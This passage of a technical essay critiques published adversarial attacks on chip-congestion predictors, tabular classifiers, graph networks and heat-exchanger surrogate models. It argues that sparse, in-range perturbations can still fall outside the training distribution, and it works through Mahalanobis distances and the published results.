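The constraint also applies to one point per cell, while the argument is about pins. CircuitNet's *Graph Features* records each cell as a rectangle. Suppose a cell is 1 micrometre wide and its left edge moves from 0.5 to 2.0 in a G-Cell that ends at 2.25. The left edge is still inside, but three-quarters of the cell is now in the next G-Cell, possibly with some of its pins. The limits should therefore be based on the cell's outermost pins. They should also leave a small margin, because the attack often moves cells up to the boundary, as with cell D in the example, and a rounding error could then put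 a pin on the wrong side.

A chip can become easier or harder to finish even if its global route stays the same. Detailed routing, which draws the exact wires, depends on where pins lie within each G-Cell. *Design Rule Violation Hotspot Prediction Based on Neural Network Ensembles* (2018) predicts design-rule violations from inputs that include the average spacing between pins in a G-Cell and the number of local nets, whose pins all lie in one G-Cell. *BEOL Stack-Aware Routability Prediction from Placement* also warns that congestion maps can miss design rules and pin density. The G-Cell limit therefore suits a predictor of global congestion but not one of design-rule violations, because moving cells within a G-Cell could change which violations occur.

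### Overlapping cells and positions between rows

The congestion attack's feasible set does not enforce two rules that every finished placement obeys. The small standard cells must sit in rows so that their power lines connect, and no two may overlap.

The attack probably breaks both rules often. According to *CircuitNet*, cells fill between 70% and 90% of the placement area. At 90%, a G-Cell of about 5 square micrometres has on average only half a square micrometre free, usually in small gaps between cells. A cell that moves to the edge of its G-Cell will therefore often overlap a neighbour, and a vertical move can leave it between two rows. Holtz and Cheng do not report how many moved cells overlap others.

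Whether overlapping cells matter depends on when the predictor is used. During global placement, cells may still overlap while the program looks for good approximate positions. A later step called legalisation moves them into rows and removes the overlaps. Liu, Sun and colleagues used their predictor during global placement, but the attacked predictors were trained on CircuitNet layouts from completed runs of a commercial placement tool, so a layout with hundreds of overlapping cells is unlike their training data.

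To test a predictor on finished placements, a tester could legalise each perturbed layout, confirm that every pin is still in its original G-Cell, and run the predictor again. Legalisation may also shift other cells, so the tester would need to recount the moved cells to check that they are still within the budget. If the prediction recovers, the attack depended on positions that no finished chip could have. If the prediction is still wrong, the result is stronger than the published one because the attack also works on legal placements.

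### Narrow nets and the wire-density map

The attack can change a prediction without changing the routing because the predictor's inputs contain finer detail than the G-Cell grid. The wire-density map uses an estimate called RUDY, short for Rectangular Uniform wire DensitY. RUDY draws the smallest rectangle around a net's pins, with width w and height h. It assumes that the net needs a wire of length w + h and spreads this length evenly over the rectangle, which gives a density of

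$$\frac{w+h}{w\,h}=\frac{1}{w}+\frac{1}{h}$$

The map adds up these densities for all nets. A change to a few cells isn't sparse in the maps. If a net spans 20 by 10 G-Cells and the cell at one end moves, w changes, and so does the net's density in all 200 G-Cells. Moving cells within a budget of 1% may therefore alter far more than 1% of the wire-density map.

Making a net very narrow can also raise its density sharply. Suppose a net lies within one G-Cell and is 2 micrometres wide and 2 high. Its density is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If a cell moves so that the net is only 0.2 micrometres wide, 1/w rises from 0.5 to 5 and the density rises to 5.5. Global routing doesn't change, because the net never leaves its G-Cell. Conversely, the congestion-free attack could lower the density by pulling apart pins that are close together.

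How much of this reaches the predictor depends on how the software fills in the maps. If it averages the density over the whole G-Cell, the result is the estimated wire length divided by the area of the G-Cell, because the narrower rectangle also covers less area. Narrowing the net then lowers the value from 4/5.06 (0.79) to 2.2/5.06 (0.43) instead of raising it.

For the pin map, by contrast, Liu, Sun and colleagues add 1/w + 1/h to a G-Cell for every pin it contains, regardless of the rectangle's area. In the example, each pin's contribution rises from 1 to 5.5. The gradient of this term is proportional to 1/w², so it is a hundred times as large at a width of 0.2 micrometres as at 2. An attack that scales its steps by the gradient will therefore tend to favour cells on narrow nets.

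CircuitNet's *Dataset Overview* confirms that the convolutional predictor uses RUDY and this pin version of it, but doesn't give the formula or a minimum width. Other implementations reduce the effect. *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* says that practical versions of RUDY set a minimum width for nets whose pins lie in a single row or column, to avoid dividing by zero. If that minimum were the size of a G-Cell and applied to all nets, the narrow net in the example would have no effect. In *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (2022), each pin contributes only its net's long-range RUDY, which presumably leaves out nets confined to one G-Cell. CircuitNet released its feature-extraction code in 2023, so a tester can check which calculation produced the maps before interpreting an attack on them.

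If fine positions are the cause, changing the inputs may be a better remedy than adversarial training. Software could move every pin to the centre of its G-Cell before computing RUDY, and set a minimum width for nets that would then have zero width. Moving a pin within its G-Cell would leave the maps unchanged, so this attack could not change the prediction. The predictor would lose some detail, but global congestion shouldn't depend on that detail if the G-Cell guarantee holds. Holtz and Cheng did not test this option.

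They also did not test whether the perturbed layouts, or the maps computed from them, resemble the training data. The random movements provide some indirect evidence, because they probably also caused many overlaps and off-row positions yet reduced the ordinary convolutional network's SSIM by less than 0.01. Illegal positions alone are therefore unlikely to explain the much larger drop under attack. But random movements do not target narrow nets, and the attack may have produced density values rare or absent in the training maps. Comparing the range of pin-density values before and after the attack would be a simple first check.

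## Why a sparse, in-range change can still be out of distribution

A sparsity budget and a range check on each element don't account for how elements vary together. A G-Cell with many pins usually also has many wires, and neighbouring points in a heat-flux profile tend to rise and fall together. An attack that changes one element but not the related ones can produce a combination that no real input has, even if each value is ordinary.

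Many attacks on tabular data allow small changes that break the relationships between fields. Of the 53 studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 34 made the size or number of changes part of the attack's objective, but only 28 enforced any relationship between fields.

### Two sensors on one pipe

Suppose two sensors measure the temperature at almost the same place on a pipe. The tester rescales the readings x₁ and x₂ so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and finds that their correlation ρ is 0.95. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a pair of readings from the mean is then

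$$D^2=\frac{x_1^2+x_2^2-2\rho x_1x_2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 95% of real pairs have a D² below 5.99, so a tester might use 5.99 as a limit. The table starts from a clean input of (1, 1).

| Readings | Elements changed | D² | Real pairs that lie farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.03 | 60% |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 40 | 2 in a billion |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 4.1 | 13% |
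| (0, 2) | 2 | 41 | 1 in a billion |

Every reading in the table is within two standard deviations of its mean, so a range check would probably accept them all. Yet the sensors would practically never record (1, −1), which changes only one reading, while (2, 2), which changes both, is fairly ordinary. When the first sensor reads 1, the second reads 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so a reading of −1 is more than six of those standard deviations too low.

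The move to (1, −1) is also longer than the move to (2, 2), but this explains only part of the difference in D². Lowering one reading by 1.41, the length of the move to (2, 2), still gives a D² of about 20. Changing more elements doesn't guarantee that the result stays in distribution either, as (0, 2) shows. The direction of the change has to match the way the readings normally vary.

The same reasoning applies to any number of features. If an attack changes only feature j, by an amount δⱼ, the squared Mahalanobis length of the change is

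$$\frac{\delta_j^2}{\sigma_j^2\,(1-R_j^2)}$$

Here σⱼ² is the feature's variance, and Rⱼ² is the share of that variance that a linear formula can predict from the other features. For the two sensors, R² is 0.9025, so a change to one reading counts about ten times as much as it would if the sensors were unrelated.

Pairwise correlations may not reveal a high R². Suppose a field is the total of 20 independent amounts with equal variance. Its correlation with each amount is only 0.22, but the amounts together determine it exactly, so its R² is 1. Changing only the total therefore makes the row invalid, as in the total-debt example.

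### Ranges, convex hull and data manifold

An input can be "within the data" in several senses, each corresponding to a different region. The marginal ranges form a box, which contains every input whose features each lie between that feature's lowest and highest values in the training data. The convex hull contains every weighted average of the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The data manifold is usually much thinner, because real inputs lie close to a curve or surface when their features depend on one another.

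A 1-ohm resistor shows the difference. Its power in watts is the square of its current in amperes. If the training data cover currents from 0 to 10 amperes, power runs from 0 to 100 watts, and all the points lie on a curve. The hull is the area between this curve and the straight line joining its ends. Suppose the clean input is 5 amperes and 25 watts.

| Perturbed input | Within both ranges | Inside the hull | On the curve |
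|---|---|---|---|
| 5 A, 80 W | Yes | No | No |
| 5 A, 40 W | Yes | Yes | No |
| 6 A, 36 W | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 5 amperes, the hull extends from 25 to 50 watts. The resistor could never produce 50 watts at that current, but the hull includes the point (5, 50) because it is the average of two real ones, (0, 0) and (10, 100). Changing only the current or only the power moves a reading off the curve, so no perturbation with a budget of one stays on it.

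An input can lie on the curve relating current to power and still be out of distribution. A reading of 12 amperes and 144 watts obeys the same physical law as the training readings, but none of them are like it. Even 6 amperes would be unusual if the equipment almost always ran below 3.

The box and the hull can also reject genuine inputs. Suppose a training set has 1,000 rows and 50 independent, continuous features. A genuine new row has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range of any given feature, so about 10% of such rows fall outside the box in at least one feature. At least as many fall outside the hull, because the hull lies inside the box.

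He et al. give two examples from COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In one, DeepFool changed a defendant's age from 83 to 18, the number of earlier offences from 0 to 38 and the stay from 0 to 799. It also changed the age category to "less than 25", so the two age fields agree. In the other, it changed the age from 80 to 18 but left the category at "greater than 45". A rule linking the two age fields would catch the second record but not the first, although 38 earlier offences by the age of 18 would be extraordinary.

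### When changing few elements helps

A sparsity budget works well if the features are nearly independent. If the two sensors had a correlation of 0, D² would be x₁² + x₂². Changing one sensor to reach (1, −1) would then give a D² of 2, the same as the clean input, while changing both to reach (2, 2) would give 8, which exceeds the limit.

With many independent features, the budget puts a bound on how much D² can rise. If an attack changes k features and leaves each within c standard deviations of its mean, D² rises by at most kc². For 50 normally distributed features, a typical row has a D² of about 50 and the 95% limit is 67.5. Moving one feature to two standard deviations from its mean adds at most 4, while moving all 50 that far gives a D² of 200. Before relying on this bound, a tester should check how well the other features together predict each one, because they can predict it well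 even when every pairwise correlation is low.

Small changes within known measurement noise are also safe, even if the underlying values are closely related. Suppose the correlation of 0.95 arises because both sensors record the same temperature, each with its own independent noise. The noise then has variance 0.05 and standard deviation 0.22. Lowering the second reading by one standard deviation gives (1, 0.78) and raises D² only from 1.03 to 1.31. The change that produced (1, −1) was nine times as large.

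More generally, suppose every reading in the training data includes independent noise with a standard deviation of s. If an attack changes k readings by at most s each, the squared Mahalanobis length of the change is at most k. The budget of k readings and the size limit of s together bound this length, but the tester needs a reliable estimate of the noise. If sensors drift together, their noise is not independent and the bound would not hold. The bound also doesn't help with layouts, which have no such noise because software records each cell's position exactly.

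### Evidence from attacks on tables

He et al. tested five attacks on three models (logistic regression, a linear support vector classifier and a small neural network) using five datasets. They recorded the number of changed features (sparsity), the straight-line length of the change (one of their measures of proximity) and its Mahalanobis length (deviation).

Two of the attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), limit how far each feature may move. FGSM takes a single gradient step. The other three look for a small overall change that flips the prediction: DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and LowProFool, the weighted attack by Ballet and colleagues.

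| Dataset and model | Attack | Features changed | Straight-line length | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | FGSM | 7.4 of 8 | 0.78 | 0.138 |
| Diabetes, logistic regression | C&W | 8.0 of 8 | 0.19 | 0.033 |
| Adult, support vector classifier | FGSM | 3.7 of 12 | 0.57 | 0.079 |
| Adult, support vector classifier | DeepFool | 3.7 of 12 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| Breast Cancer, logistic regression | FGSM | 30.0 of 30 | 1.53 | 0.71 |
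| Breast Cancer, neural network | FGSM | 29.8 of 30 | 1.42 | 0.28 |

On the Diabetes data, C&W and FGSM both had a success rate of 75%. C&W changed more features than FGSM but deviated only a quarter as much. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, FGSM and DeepFool changed the same number of features on average, but FGSM deviated almost nine times as much.

Sparser attacks did not consistently deviate less. Ranking the attacks by the straight-line length of their changes gave the same order as ranking them by deviation in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. Ranking them by the number of changed features gave that order in only two. These counts leave out C&W on the support vector classifier, where it rarely succeeded.

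The direction of a change also matters, as in the sensor example. On the Breast Cancer data, FGSM's changes for two models were similar in length and affected similar numbers of features, but the deviation was 2.5 times as large for logistic regression as for the other model. That difference must come mainly from the direction of the changes.

This is a limited test of sparsity because none of the attacks had a sparsity budget. They all changed nearly every numerical feature, so the number of changed features hardly varied. The averages also include failed attempts, and successful changes by DeepFool, C&W and LowProFool tended to deviate more than failed ones. The inputs that fooled a model were therefore probably less typical than the averages suggest.

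The deviation values look too small. On the Diabetes data, a change with a straight-line length of 0.78 should have a Mahalanobis length of at least 0.28 if the features have unit variance, or at least 0.55 if they run from 0 to 1. The reported value is 0.14. The covariances may come from data on a different scale, which would also affect how the attacks compare.

### A larger benchmark

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 11 datasets and four models, two of them transformers, and found more variation in the number of changed features. It dropped LowProFool and added the basic iterative method (BIM), which is similar to PGD but starts from the clean input. It also reported an outlier rate, the share of perturbed rows whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a limit from the chi-squared distribution, like the 5.99 limit for two features.

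| Dataset | Attack | Features changed | Outlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | FGSM and BIM, on neural networks | 72–99% of numerical columns, at most 1% of category columns | At or near 100% |
| Adult | PGD | About 50% of category columns, plus numerical ones | At or near 100% |
| Electricity | FGSM and BIM, on neural networks | 99% of numerical columns, no category columns | 60–88% |
| Electricity | C&W | 64–69% of numerical columns | 2–9% |
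| Higgs | DeepFool | 17–24% | 12–25% |
| MiniBooNE | C&W | 5–28% | 20–79% |

On Electricity and on Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, the attacks that changed fewer features produced fewer outliers. But those attacks also moved the rows a shorter distance, so the number of changed features may not be the reason. On Adult, FGSM and BIM changed about 4 to 7 of the 105 columns when they attacked neural networks, while PGD changed about 50. Nearly all the perturbed rows were outliers in both cases. With rates this close to 100%, any difference between the attacks would be hard to detect.

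The clearest example of sparse changes producing outliers is MiniBooNE, another particle physics dataset, where C&W altered at most 14 of the 50 features on average, yet up to 79% of the perturbed rows were outliers. By contrast, on phoneme, a speech dataset with five features, BIM usually changed at least 80% of the features, but only 11% of the perturbed rows were outliers against one model. Because the datasets differ, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of sparsity.

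It is also unclear what the outlier rate measures. The published formula uses the distance between the clean and perturbed rows, so an unchanged row can never be an outlier. But on jm1, a software defect dataset, C&W changed no features when it attacked logistic regression, and its outlier rates on that dataset ranged from 16% to 78%. The software may instead have measured the distance from the mean of the data. If so, the rates would include clean rows that were already unusual, and He and colleagues don't report how many.

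If the software did follow the formula, the limit is unsuitable because it is based on how far a real row lies from the mean, and two real rows are usually farther apart than that. For 50 normally distributed features, about 96% of pairs of unrelated real rows exceed the 95% limit. If an attack replaced each row with another real one, almost all of the replacements would therefore be classed as outliers.

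The formula can also miss an abnormal result. In the sensor example, the pair (1, 0.5) has a D² of 3.1, which is within the limit. Lowering the second reading by 0.7 gives a change with a squared length of 5.0, which also passes, but the resulting pair (1, −0.2) has a D² of 14.6, which is over the limit.

A better experiment would keep the straight-line length of the change fixed, vary only the number of changed features, and compare the perturbed rows' distances from the mean with those of the clean rows. Neither study did this, so although the evidence shows that sparsity is an unreliable sign of plausibility, we can't tell how much sparsity itself affects plausibility.

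### Small changes to graphs

A circuit's netlist, which lists its cells and the nets connecting them, can be written as a graph of nodes joined by edges. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, an attack that changes edges and node features to make a model misclassify a chosen node. They limited the total number of changes but argued that this might not keep the graph realistic, so they also required the attack to preserve the graph's degree distribution, which is the share of nodes with each number of edges.

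In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree d falls roughly as d^(−α), a pattern called a power law. Nettack estimates the exponent as

$$\alpha\approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}$$

Here n is the number of nodes whose degree dᵢ is at least a chosen minimum, d_min. The attack then uses a likelihood-ratio test to compare the fit of one exponent for both graphs with the fit of a separate exponent for each. If separate exponents fit clearly better, the attack rejects the change. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) still uses this test. It also describes Nettack's check on node features, which uses random walks to find features that plausibly occur with those the node already has.

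The feature check covers feature combinations, but the degree test doesn't depend on which nodes are connected. Suppose an attack replaces the edges A-B and C-D with A-D and C-B. Every node keeps its degree, so the test finds no difference, even if the new edges join two parts of the graph that were far apart.

A test on the whole graph is also insensitive to local changes. *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the citation network Cora with 2,485 nodes. In a graph of that size, adding an edge between two nodes of degree 2 gives each of them 50% more connections, but changes the average logarithm in the formula by only 0.0003 if the fit includes every node.

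The *Structack* attack adds edges between distant nodes that have low degree (few connections). Hussain and colleagues show that, in a common type of graph network, a node's influence on its neighbour shrinks as either node's degree grows. Edges between low-degree nodes therefore do more damage. Edges between distant nodes also tend to join different communities, which misleads models that rely on connected nodes having the same label.

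The first experiments in *Structack* add 5% as many edges as the graph already has. On Cora, that is 253 edges, which change only 0.008% of the entries in the matrix that records which nodes are connected. But each new edge joins a different pair of nodes, so 506 nodes, a fifth of the graph, would each gain a neighbour. The new edges can also lower a node's clustering, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are connected. If a node has two neighbours and they are connected, its clustering is 1, and adding a distant third neighbour connected to neither reduces it to 1/3.

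Nettack also leaves local traces, despite its degree test. *DeepInsight* (2021) examined which properties of the target node changed most. Nettack tended to connect the target to low-degree nodes, which raised three measures of the target's centrality, including its degree. In Polblogs, a denser network of political blogs, Nettack mainly increased the number of neighbours the target shared with other nodes.

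However, a few changes can leave several statistics of the whole graph nearly intact. *Node Injection for Class-specific Network Poisoning* (2023) compared such statistics before and after two attacks that add new nodes. The power-law exponent stayed similar, and the number of triangles (three nodes all connected to one another) rose only slightly in most cases. The paper attributes this to the very small budget. These statistics might still not reveal an abnormal region around the target.

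*Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (2020) criticises earlier work for assuming that a small enough budget makes an attack unnoticeable. It proposes measuring the attack's effect on degree assortativity, the correlation between the degrees of connected nodes. This measure can detect some edge swaps that leave every degree unchanged.

Netlists need different checks from citation networks. A power law may not fit their degree distribution, and the type of each cell fixes many of its connections. A two-input logic gate has two input pins, so adding a third input connection would make the netlist invalid. Even a valid rewiring can change what the circuit does and how its wires run, so the tester would need to recompute the correct answer.

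The congestion attack by Holtz and Cheng avoids this problem because it moves cells without changing their connections, so statistics that depend only on the netlist, including degree distribution and assortativity, stay the same. The attack may still disturb the relationship between connections and positions, since placement tools usually put connected cells close together. A tester could check this by comparing the widths and heights of the nets attached to the moved cells with those of similar nets in the training layouts.

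## A test case: altering single inputs to a heat-exchanger model

A heat exchanger transfers heat from a hot wall to a fluid flowing past it. Engineers may need to know the fluid's pressure and velocity deep inside the exchanger, where they cannot place sensors, and a flow simulation takes too long to run continuously. They therefore train a surrogate, a fast model that replaces the simulation. A March 2026 study attacked four such surrogates with perturbed inputs that it claimed were sparse, physically plausible and undetectable by standard checks. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (Roy, Chakraborty and Alam, 2026) later built a defence on its results.

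The attack limits how many inputs it changes and the range of each value, but these limits are not enough to keep the altered inputs within the training distribution when inputs depend on one another. The study describes its training data in enough detail for a reader to check whether the altered inputs fall outside that distribution.

### The inputs, the surrogates and the attack

The data consist of 1,546 simulations, 1,236 for training and 310 for testing. Each simulation has 102 inputs. Two are the fluid's velocity at the inlet, from 4 to 5 metres per second, and its temperature there, from 263 to 323 kelvin. The other 100 give the heat flux, the heat entering through each unit of wall area, at 100 points along the wall. The output is the pressure and three velocity components at each of 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all.

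The four surrogates are neural operators, networks that turn a whole input curve into a whole output field:

- S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat-flux values in order with a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at each point and passes on only the final state.
- POD-DeepONet builds each output field by adding up 32 fixed patterns computed from the training simulations. The network predicts only the amount of each pattern.
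- NOMAD multiplies an encoding of the inputs by an encoding of the position, then passes the result through a further network.
- MIMONet joins the two encodings end to end instead of multiplying them.

On the clean test cases, their average errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%.

For each test case, the attack picks 1, 3, 5 or 10 of the 102 inputs and gives each a new value within one standard deviation of its training mean. The inlet velocity can range from 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second, and a heat-flux value from 6,285 to 18,891 watts per square metre (W/m²). The search method, differential evolution, keeps a pool of candidate changes and repeatedly recombines the best ones, using only the surrogate's predictions. An attack succeeds if it changes the prediction by more than 30%.

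The new value must lie within one standard deviation of the input's mean, but the change itself can be larger. An input that starts two standard deviations below its mean can move by as much as three.

### How often the attack succeeded

The table gives the share of the 310 test cases in which the prediction changed by more than 30%. For comparison, the last column shows the results when the researchers changed three inputs at random, with 50 tries per test case.

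| Surrogate | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | 3 random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 0.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 0% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 1.9% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 1.0% |

S-DeepONet was the most vulnerable surrogate once the attack could change three inputs. Its predictions changed by up to 62.8%, compared with maximums of 37% to 48% for the other surrogates.

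The random changes show that the search matters, but the comparison is uneven. With three inputs, the search could evaluate up to 18,000 candidates for each test case. In the one-input version, each random try had a 1 in 102 chance of picking the inlet velocity, so about 60% of the test cases never had their velocity changed. Random testing would probably do better if it concentrated on the two inlet values.

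The rates could also be higher with a different attack method. In a direct comparison on NOMAD with ten inputs, projected gradient descent succeeded in 82% of cases and differential evolution in 66%.

### The effective perturbation dimension

To explain why the surrogates differ, the researchers measured how strongly each input affects the output. The sensitivity sᵢ is the length of the change in the whole output field per unit of change in input i, for a very small change. The effective perturbation dimension is then

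$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

It estimates how many inputs really matter. The estimate is 102 if all 102 inputs have the same sensitivity and 1 if only one has any effect. For four inputs with sensitivities of 6, 2, 1 and 1, it is 10²/42, or about 2.4.

The researchers then approximate the largest relative change that an attack on k inputs can cause as

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\lVert s\rVert_2}{\lVert f(b)\rVert_2}\cdot\rho(k),\qquad \rho(k)=\sqrt{\frac{s_{(1)}^2+\dots+s_{(k)}^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}}$$

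Here f(b) is the prediction for the clean input b, ε is the size of each change, and s₍₁₎ is the largest sensitivity, s₍₂₎ the next largest and so on. The left-hand factor measures the surrogate's overall sensitivity, and ρ(k) measures how much of it lies in the k most sensitive inputs. ρ(1) is provably at least 1/√d_eff, so when d_eff is low, changing one input can cause much of the error that changing all of them would cause. The approximation assumes that different inputs change the output in unrelated ways.

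The table shows the published values. The last column, ‖s‖₂, follows from the other two because it equals 102 times the mean sensitivity divided by √d_eff.

| Surrogate | d_eff | Mean sensitivity | Overall sensitivity ‖s‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| POD-DeepONet | 1.02 | 0.0003 | 0.030 |
| S-DeepONet | 4.35 | 0.0008 | 0.039 |
| NOMAD | 31.3 | 0.0022 | 0.040 |
| MIMONet | 31.9 | 0.0023 | 0.042 |

When only one input is altered, the success rates broadly follow the dimension. POD-DeepONet has the highest rate, followed by S-DeepONet, and the other two models are well behind. POD-DeepONet's rate hardly rises as the budget grows, because its other inputs have almost no effect.

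The researchers also attribute POD-DeepONet's limited errors to its low mean sensitivity, but their formula depends on ‖s‖₂, which is only about a quarter lower for POD-DeepONet than for the other surrogates. The mean sensitivity is low mainly because about 100 of the model's inputs have almost no effect on its output. Their other explanation, that a sum of 32 fixed patterns cannot differ much from the fields in the training data, is more convincing.

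A low dimension isn't necessarily a fault, because if the real flow depends mostly on the inlet velocity, an accurate surrogate should too. The measure also describes tiny changes around a real input, while the attack can move a value by up to three standard deviations.

### One number determines a hundred inputs

The researchers give two reasons for thinking that the perturbed inputs stay in-distribution. They say the inputs remain inside the convex hull of the training data because each new value lies within one standard deviation of its mean. They also expect the inputs to stay close to the data manifold and pass a Mahalanobis distance check because only a few values change.

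Appendix A of the study gives the ranges from which the researchers drew the simulations, and these show how few numbers vary. Every heat-flux profile has the form

$$q(z)=q_{\max}\sin\left(\frac{\pi z}{H}\right)$$

where z is the position along the wall, H is its length and q_max is the peak flux, between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m². The 100 flux values all follow from q_max, so three numbers determine the 102 inputs. Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, give the same formula for what appears to be the same dataset, with the same number of simulations and output points.

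Changing one flux value and leaving the other 99 alone produces a profile that no value of q_max could give. The profile also lies outside the convex hull, because any weighted average of these sine curves has the same shape, with a peak value between theirs. To change the heat flux and stay in the family, an attack would have to change q_max, which alters all 98 flux values between the zeros at the two ends, far more than any of the budgets allow.

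The problem is worst at the ends of the wall, where the flux is zero in every simulation. The study calculates one mean and one standard deviation for all 100 points together, so the lowest replacement value is 6,285 W/m² at every point, and the attack cannot change the flux at an end by less than that.

When attacks on S-DeepONet alter three inputs, they cluster at the last three of the 100 points. Even in a profile that peaks at 20,000 W/m², the unaltered values at those points are only about 1,270, 630 and 0. The researchers attribute the clustering to the recurrent network, whose final state depends most on the last values it processes. Another reason may be that the last value never varies in training, so the surrogate has no examples of how the flow responds to it.

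The published flux statistics do not match the stated range of peaks. If q_max were spread evenly between 8,000 and 20,000 W/m², the flux values would average about 8,800 with a standard deviation of about 5,000. The reported mean is 12,588 and the standard deviation is 6,303, which would fit peaks between roughly 18,000 and 22,000. Whichever is correct, the flux is zero at the ends, and altering a single point breaks the sine curve.

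### The distance with a little sensor noise

The researchers relied on the bound for independent features rather than computing Mahalanobis distances for the perturbed inputs. Under this bound, each replacement value adds at most 1 to the squared distance. With 102 inputs, a typical real case has a squared distance about 25 below the 95% limit of 127, so even ten changes would rarely push a case over the limit.

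But the flux values are perfectly correlated. Because the simulated profiles contain no noise, their covariance matrix has no inverse and the distance is undefined. To get a number, suppose that real flux sensors add independent noise with a standard deviation of 100 W/m². At the end of the wall, noise is then the only source of variation. Raising the last value from 0 to 6,285 gives a change with a squared Mahalanobis length of

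$$\left(\frac{6{,}285}{100}\right)^2\approx 3{,}950$$

The table compares this with other changes of a single value. The clean profile peaks at 14,000 W/m².

| Point changed | Clean value (W/m²) | New value (W/m²) | Squared length | Study's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the wall | 0 | 6,285 | 3,950 | 1 |
| End of the wall | 0 | 12,588 | 15,800 | 1 |
| End of the wall | 0 | 18,891 | 35,700 | 1 |
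| Middle of the wall | 14,000 | 18,891 | 2,340 | 1 |
| Middle of the wall | 14,000 | 14,500 | 24 | 1 |

In the middle, the flux varies from one simulation to the next, but the other 99 values indicate what it should be. A typical case would stay within the limit only if the flux changed by no more than about 500 W/m², while the attack can choose from a range of more than 12,000 W/m².

The result does not depend much on the assumed noise. In a typical case, the smallest possible change at the end of the wall would pass only if the noise were almost 1,300 W/m², about 9% of the peak in this profile.

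### Which attacks are in distribution

The simulations draw the inlet velocity and temperature independently of each other and of the heat flux, so changing either one to another value in its range gives a combination that could have appeared in the training data. When an attack could change only one input, every successful attack on MIMONet, NOMAD and POD-DeepONet changed one of these two values, as did 79% of the successful attacks on S-DeepONet. These perturbed inputs are both sparse and in-distribution, as the researchers claim.

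Altering three inputs takes the example outside the training distribution, because there are only two inlet values and the third change has to be to the heat flux. The results that make S-DeepONet look so fragile, including the 94.5%, therefore come from out-of-distribution inputs.

The claim that the attacks are undetectable has a similar limit. The researchers checked whether the surrogates' outputs, not the inputs, fell within three standard deviations of the outputs for clean test cases. All successful one-input attacks passed. Of the successful three-input attacks, 28% passed for POD-DeepONet, 9% for MIMONet and none for NOMAD or S-DeepONet. No successful ten-input attack passed for any surrogate. Monitoring outputs with this check would therefore have flagged every successful three-input attack on S-DeepONet.

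### Whether the new predictions are wrong

The study measures the error of a perturbed input b′ as

$$\frac{\lVert f(b')-f(b)\rVert_2}{\lVert f(b)\rVert_2}$$

which, like Kong and Ge's measure, captures sensitivity rather than distance from the correct answer. If G is the simulator, a tester needs to know

$$\frac{\lVert f(b')-G(b')\rVert_2}{\lVert G(b')\rVert_2}$$

and computing this requires a new simulation for each perturbed input.

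The difference matters most for the inlet velocity. Raising it by 19%, from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, should raise the velocities inside the exchanger by about as much. Pressure differences should rise by between 19% and 42%, because they grow in proportion to velocity in slow, smooth flow and roughly with its square in turbulent flow. A perfect surrogate would predict all these changes, and the study would count them as error.

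The results for the separate output fields suggest that this happened. In the successful one-input attacks, the velocity component u changed by an average of 15% to 17%. u must be the component in the main direction of flow, because it is the only one that reaches 4 or 5 metres per second.

The surrogates seem to have followed a real change in the flow in u, their main velocity component, based on a rough calculation. If the attack on POD-DeepONet succeeded on the slowest 24.5% of test cases, with inlet velocities from 4.0 to about 4.25, and raised each to the highest permitted value, inlet velocity would rise by 16% on average. A correct surrogate would predict a similar rise in u, and the study reports an average change of 16.0%. For MIMONet and NOMAD, the same calculation gives 18%, and the reported figure is 17.3%.

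The changes in the other fields may include real errors. Pressure changed by between 61% and 73%, and the velocity component w by between 35% and 47%, both more than the faster inlet should cause. But the pressure figures are hard to interpret, because they cannot refer to absolute pressure, which stays within about 2% of 100,000 pascals in the training data. If the researchers measured pressure relative to some other reference value, the percentages depend on that value.

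There is much stronger evidence that the heat-flux attacks on S-DeepONet cause real errors. Raising the last three flux values to 12,600 W/m² in a profile that peaks at 14,000 adds only about 4% to the total heat, so the flow should hardly change. About half of the successful three-input attacks on S-DeepONet altered only heat flux, and they changed its predictions by 43% on average. The surrogate is almost certainly wrong on these inputs, but they are also the ones that lie far outside its training data.

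So the only attacks that clearly show an error use out-of-distribution inputs, which the exchanger's simulations never produced.

New simulations could settle the question in a reasonable time. According to Appendix A, each simulation took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor. Simulating all of the about 185 successful one-input attacks on the four surrogates would therefore take one such machine 6 to 12 days. The tester would first need to establish the original settings, because the appendix describes smooth (laminar) flow, but Kobayashi and colleagues used a turbulence model.

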